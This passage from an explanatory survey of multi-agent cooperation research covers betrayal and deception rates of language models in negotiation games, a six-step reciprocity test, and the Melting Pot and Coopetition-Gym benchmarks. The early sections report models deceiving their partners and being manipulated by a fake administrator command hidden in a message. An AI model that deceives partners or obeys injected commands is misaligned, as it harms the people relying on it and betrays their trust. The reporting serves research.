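Overall, the rate ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini to 51 per cent for Kimi. Duffy and colleagues call these "betrayal rates", but a broken promise isn't necessarily deliberate. A player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, while supporting a unit requires exactly the right order, and the models often got support orders wrong. The pattern in the table could therefore reflect clumsy play as well as treachery. Repeated runs of the judge on a sample of 50 messages also showed only moderate agreement.

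Alliances weakened as the balance of power changed. As a player gained territory, almost every model rated its relations with the others as more hostile. The rewards hadn't changed, but a stronger neighbour is a greater threat.

Alliances may also hold a strong player back. OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2 when the players couldn't negotiate, but when they could, its lead was so small that it could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 tended not to take territory from its allies.

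The models were also open to manipulation. In one experiment, all the other powers considered Turkey an enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiation to change that. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. A fake administrator command hidden in a message worked 31 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for lies. All the targets used the same small model, so other models may be harder to manipulate.

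More recent models also deceive their partners. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), which uses a different conquest game with negotiated deals, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a deception rate of 31.2 per cent and the study's standard agents had a rate of 20.2 per cent. Humans won significantly more often than the standard agents. They promised support in about one in every 16 deals, while the agents promised it in more than one in every three. The humans may have won partly because they gave less away.

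### Enforcement, refusal and outsiders

Most of these methods rely on something outside the agents to enforce agreements. The game carries out binding contracts, and the training program delivers LIO's payments and DRIVE's transfers. Agents from different owners would need a third party to detect and penalize broken promises. The copying program in Gifting shows that reliable reciprocity can sometimes replace enforcement, and Baker's agents formed pairs in Prisoner's Buddy without contracts. But Hughes and colleagues' ordinary learners never developed such reciprocity on their own.

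A LIO agent also can't reject a payment, which automatically becomes part of the reward it learns to maximise. Whether this is fair depends on whether the payment has any value outside training. If it does, the recipient in the example with a payment of 3 ends up with 1, which is better than the 0 it would get from mutual defection. If the payment is only a number that the training program adds, the recipient really gets −2, and the payer has exploited it. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more capable agent might accept some payments and reject others, but leave open how to stop agents from using payments to exploit each other. Hughes and colleagues' system sometimes makes agents propose a contract during training, but they can decline to propose one afterwards.

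Agents outside a contract have even less say over it. In Gifting, two agents that sign contracts raise their rewards from 1/3 to 1/2 each, taking the whole gain from the third, whose reward drops from 1/3 to 0. Giving all three agents access to contracts only affects which one is left out. The average reward stays at 1/3 because they still share a prize of 1.

Hughes and colleagues compare the exchange of chips to economic activity, but warn against reading much into such a simple model. The exchange also resembles a cartel, whose members cooperate at everyone else's expense. A designer who measures only the partners' results will count this as a success, so the measure should include every agent the agreement affects.

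## Testing whether an agent changes its stance

An agent that cooperates in a test may be responding to its co-players, or it may still be acting on the reward weights from its training, following the habits of one familiar partner, or reading a marker that labels its teammates. To show that the agent changes its stance, a researcher has to rule out the last three explanations one at a time.

### A test in six steps

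1. **Freeze the agent's weights and restore the game's original rewards.** With frozen weights, any change during an episode comes from the policy and not from further learning. If the policy receives the reward-sharing weights as an input, as Baker's agents did, the researcher sets that input to selfish. Otherwise a frozen policy will act exactly as before, so the researcher also needs to train a copy on the original rewards for a while. If the copy stops cooperating, the cooperation depended on the sharing.
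2. **Play the agent against one partner that always cooperates and one that always defects.** This exposes agents that cooperate or defect whatever their partner does.
3. **Replace a familiar partner with an unfamiliar one.** Agents that trained together may share a convention that nobody else follows. Du and colleagues argue that an agent has to reciprocate with like-minded strangers and resist exploitation by others, so the test needs strangers of both kinds.
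4. **Switch the partner's behaviour in the middle of an episode.** The delay is the number of rounds from the partner's first changed move to the agent's response. (In the Apple-Pear experiments, it was several episodes.) The researcher should test switches in both directions, vary their timing and include episodes without a switch. Otherwise an agent that always defects towards the end of an episode could appear to be responding.
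5. **Remove the team markers.** If the agent then treats everyone alike, it was relying on the labels. A blank input can also confuse a policy that never saw one in training, so swapping the markers is a useful second check. An agent that keeps helping a "teammate" that attacks it is following the label.
6. **Report each agent's result as well as the total.** A high total can come from cooperation that benefits everyone or from one agent taking advantage of another.

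### Scoring ten rounds

The second step gives a simple measure:

reciprocity score = defections against the constant defector − defections against the constant cooperator

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each partner, with the payoffs from earlier. It defects nine times against the defector and once against the cooperator, so it scores 8. The table compares it with four other policies, using average results for the one that chooses at random:

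| Agent | Defections against defector | Defections against cooperator | Score | Reward against defector | Reward against cooperator | Cooperator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example agent | 9 | 1 | 8 | −2 | 22 | 16 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 0 | 9 | −2 | 20 | 20 |
| Always cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 | −20 | 20 | 20 |
| Always defects | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 | −20 |
| Tosses a coin | 5 | 5 | 0 | −10 | 30 | 0 |

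The last three agents all score 0, although one gives everything away and another takes everything it can. Their rewards distinguish them, but reward alone would be a poor measure of reciprocity because the constant defector earns the most against both partners.

One pair of ten-round games is a noisy test. An agent that chooses each move by coin toss would score at least 1 about 41 per cent of the time, so a threshold as low as Baker's (one extra defection) is reliable only for an average over many games. The same agent would score 8 or more only about once in 5,000 attempts.

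A high score doesn't show that the agent can return to cooperation. An agent that cooperates until its partner first defects, and then always defects, also scores 9. The fourth step distinguishes this agent from tit-for-tat. If the partner defects for five rounds and then cooperates for five, tit-for-tat returns to cooperation one round after the partner does, while the other agent keeps defecting.

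A slow response can look like an advantage when it is measured by reward. When a partner starts to cooperate, each extra round in which the agent keeps defecting earns it 2 more than cooperating would and lowers the partner's reward by 4. When a partner starts to defect, each extra round of cooperation lowers the agent's own reward by 2. Researchers should therefore report the two delays separately.

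### Measuring exploitation and equality

The table shows how far a defector can exploit an agent and how far the agent exploits others. Against the constant defector, an agent that always defected would earn 0, whereas the example agent loses 2 and the constant cooperator loses 20. An agent's exploitation of others shows up as a lower reward for the constant cooperator, which earns 20 with tit-for-tat, 16 with the example agent and −20 with the constant defector. Two scripted partners can't reveal every weakness, so training a new agent against the frozen one, as in Littman's soccer experiment, is a tougher test.

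Exploitation doesn't show up in average rewards. If a constant defector plays a constant cooperator for ten rounds, the defector earns 40 and the cooperator earns −20, an average of 10. Two agents that choose their actions by coin toss can also expect to average 10, but their expected rewards are equal.

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, measure equality with a formula based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. For m players with returns r₁ to rₘ:

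equality = 1 − (sum of |rᵢ − rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2m × sum of all returns)

The equality score is 1 when all players earn equal returns. When only one player earns anything, the formula gives 1/m for m players, not the 0 that Leibo and colleagues describe. That is 0.5 for two players and 0.125 for eight, so equality scores from groups of different sizes are hard to compare.

The formula also counts negative returns as 0. The exploited cooperator's −20 becomes 0, so the pair has an equality of 0.5, the same as if the cooperator had lost nothing. Two agents that earn 1 each have the same equality as two that earn 20 each. Equality is therefore useful only alongside the total and individual rewards.

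### Melting Pot: tests with strangers

Melting Pot provides ready-made partners for the third step. Leibo and colleagues built 21 environments, which they call substrates, and trained a "background population" of co-players. Each test scenario combines a substrate with a background population, and the first release had about 85 scenarios. Agents can train on a substrate without limit, but they meet the background population only in the test, when they can no longer learn. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents already know the substrate so that the test isolates how they cope with unfamiliar individuals.

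Some of the co-players react to the others. In Clean Up, for example, one cleans the river only if other players are cleaning. The suite has three kinds of scenario:

- In **resident** mode, the tested agents outnumber the strangers. This usually tests whether their cooperation survives a few newcomers.
- In **visitor** mode, the strangers are the majority, so an agent may have to pick up their conventions.
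- In **universalisation** mode, copies of one policy fill every place. A policy that only picks apples in Clean Up may do well beside a cleaner, but a group of its copies will have no apples to pick.

Leibo and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority of the traffic or most of it, so the cars have to work in both cases.

Three algorithms trained for a billion steps per agent, as did "prosocial" versions that shared rewards. Scores in each scenario ranged from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. In the Stag Hunt, the prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well as the selfish ones when playing with their training partners. With strangers, the prosocial versions scored closer to random play, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents did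 significantly better than random. None of the algorithms learned the suite's two cooking games, even with their training partners.

The main score is the average return of the tested agents and excludes the unfamiliar background players they meet, so an agent can move up the ranking by taking from those players. On average, the background players earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, but the prosocial agents scored lower overall.

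### A contest won by a hard-coded policy

Melting Pot later became the basis of a public contest in 2023, described in *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024). The contest used four substrates, including Clean Up and a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 7 to 16 players. The organisers tested entries from 23 teams in 51 scenarios whose co-players they had kept hidden. Eight teams scored above the best earlier baseline.

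Those eight teams used methods including hard-coded programs, rule-based programs and reinforcement learning. The winning policy was hard-coded for particular substrates. A policy can therefore score well with strangers without any general ability to work out how to treat them, if its programmer knows the environment well enough.

Teams could also adjust their agents using 12 of the 51 scenarios in the final. For ten days beforehand, they could submit agents, see their scores on those 12 and make changes. They had no details of the co-players, but they could still favour changes that happened to work in those scenarios. Leaving the 12 out of the final would have made the contest stricter.

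In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated each entry's social abilities from its performance in scenarios that demanded different amounts of each ability. The entries with the highest total scores were more likely to score highly in scenarios that required no prosocial ability, and some lower-ranked entries were better at cooperating.

Suppose half of the scenarios require cooperation. One entry scores 0.6 in those and 1.4 in the rest, while another scores 0.9 in both. The first wins with an average of 1.0 to 0.9, although the second does better where cooperation is required. Tešić and colleagues suggest that at least one leading team may have optimised for the scenarios where cooperation was unnecessary. Their estimates depend on labels describing what each scenario demands, and they say these labels need improvement.

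A 2024 contest for language-model agents also held back its final scenarios to stop developers from designing agents around particular environments or co-players, according to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025).

### Coopetition-Gym: changing trust and hidden benefits

Melting Pot changes the co-players but keeps the environment familiar. Coopetition-Gym, which Pant and Yu released in May 2026, has 20 environments where agents choose how much to cooperate on a continuous scale. In some of them, conditions change during an episode or agents don't know what cooperation is worth.

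In the trust environments, trust is a number between 0 and 1 that the program updates after every step and uses in calculating payoffs. It isn't an agent's belief about its partner. If T is the current level and the partner's latest action is as cooperative or as hostile as the scale allows, the update is approximately:

after cooperation: T + 0.1 × (1 − T)

after defection: T − 0.3 × T

One defection lowers trust from 0.9 to 0.63, and the partner then needs 13 steps of full cooperation to restore it. An agent that briefly defects to test its partner can therefore be worse off long afterwards.

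One environment is modelled on the alliance between the carmakers Renault and Nissan. Its 60 steps cover an early period of growing trust, a period of mature cooperation and a governance crisis, with different trust dynamics in each. This comes closer to a changing relationship than most of the experiments in the field. But if the crisis always starts at the same step, an agent can learn when to expect it without learning to recognise it. A tester should therefore vary when each phase starts, just as they should vary when a partner switches.

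In SynergySearch, two agents don't know how valuable their cooperation is. Their joint bonus is the geometric mean of their contributions multiplied by a hidden number, γ. If both contribute 25, the bonus is 5 when γ = 0.2 and 20 when γ = 0.8. If either contributes nothing, the bonus is 0 whatever γ is, so neither agent can learn γ alone. Researchers can test whether the agents learn γ by comparing their later contributions in episodes with high and low γ. A difference would show that the agents had updated their beliefs about the rewards, not that they were reciprocating.

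Pant and Yu also let researchers train on three versions of the same payoffs: each agent's own, its own plus a weighted share of its partners', or the group's average. The results below are average returns for the second version, so they are comparable only within a column:

| Method | Static interdependence | Trust | Collective action | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAC | 65,364 | 65,496 | 1,272,300 | 122,285 |
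| COMA | 69,613 | 58,567 | 804,437 | 126,145 |
| LOLA | 30,950 | 41,160 | 460,801 | 78,460 |
| MAPPO | 37,480 | 28,990 | 89,460 | 62,120 |
| IPPO | 13,489 | – | 38,490 | 31,450 |
| Tit-for-tat | 33,066 | 44,762 | 610,835 | 110,098 |
| Random actions | 17,595 | 32,418 | 56,780 | 42,680 |

ISAC and IPPO both train each agent independently, but ISAC was the most consistent method, while IPPO did worse than random actions in all three classes shown. In the reciprocity games, a tit-for-tat rule that copies the partner's last level of cooperation beat 12 of the 16 learning algorithms, including LOLA, which is designed to influence how its co-players learn.

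A high return in these games isn't evidence that an agent changes its stance. In all five collective-action environments, ISAC earned only 0.6 to 1.3 per cent more than the best policy that repeats the same action at every step. An agent that never responded to other agents could therefore have earned about 99 per cent of ISAC's return.

The second version of the rewards also inflates returns, because each agent's weights add up to more than 1. In 11 of the 20 environments, the top-ranked type of algorithm changed when agents trained only on their own payoffs. A study that doesn't restore the original rewards may therefore be ranking algorithms by how well they suit the sharing weights.

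Coopetition-Gym includes a test that resembles the fourth step. One agent cooperates at half of its maximum level, then starts defecting at a point between 50 and 99 per cent of the way through the episode. In 504 trials, defecting never both raised the agent's own return and lowered its partners'. The partners cooperated at a fixed level throughout, so the test shows the environments' payoffs, not how a trained agent would respond. A researcher could test a trained agent's stance by making it the scripted defector's partner.

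### When the score is wrong

An agent may do well in the second step because it recognises the test partners. If it trained with constant cooperators and constant defectors, it could have learned one response to each without learning how to treat partners in between. A partner that cooperates 80 per cent of the time, or defects only after being exploited, is harder to recognise.

The score can reveal a more direct leak. Before the first move, an agent should be unable to tell the two partners apart, so it should be equally likely to defect against either in the first round. Its average score over many ten-round games therefore can't exceed 9. If it does, the agent is identifying its partner some other way, such as by the partner's colour or starting position.

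A low score can be misleading too. An agent that looks for the best reply will defect against a constant defector, and also against a constant cooperator once it discovers that the cooperator never retaliates. It therefore scores close to 0, like an agent that can only defect. Adding tit-for-tat as a third partner distinguishes the two, because only the first agent will cooperate with it. In Chicken, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, a well-adapted agent should have a negative score.

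Finally, testing an agent at different stages of training can make learning look like reciprocity. Suppose an agent defects against everyone in one round out of ten early in training and in nine out of ten later. If the researcher tests it against the cooperator at the early stage and against the defector at the later one, it scores 8, the same as the agent in the example, even though it treated both partners the same way at each stage. Both tests have to use the same saved version of the agent, and its memory has to start empty in each episode.
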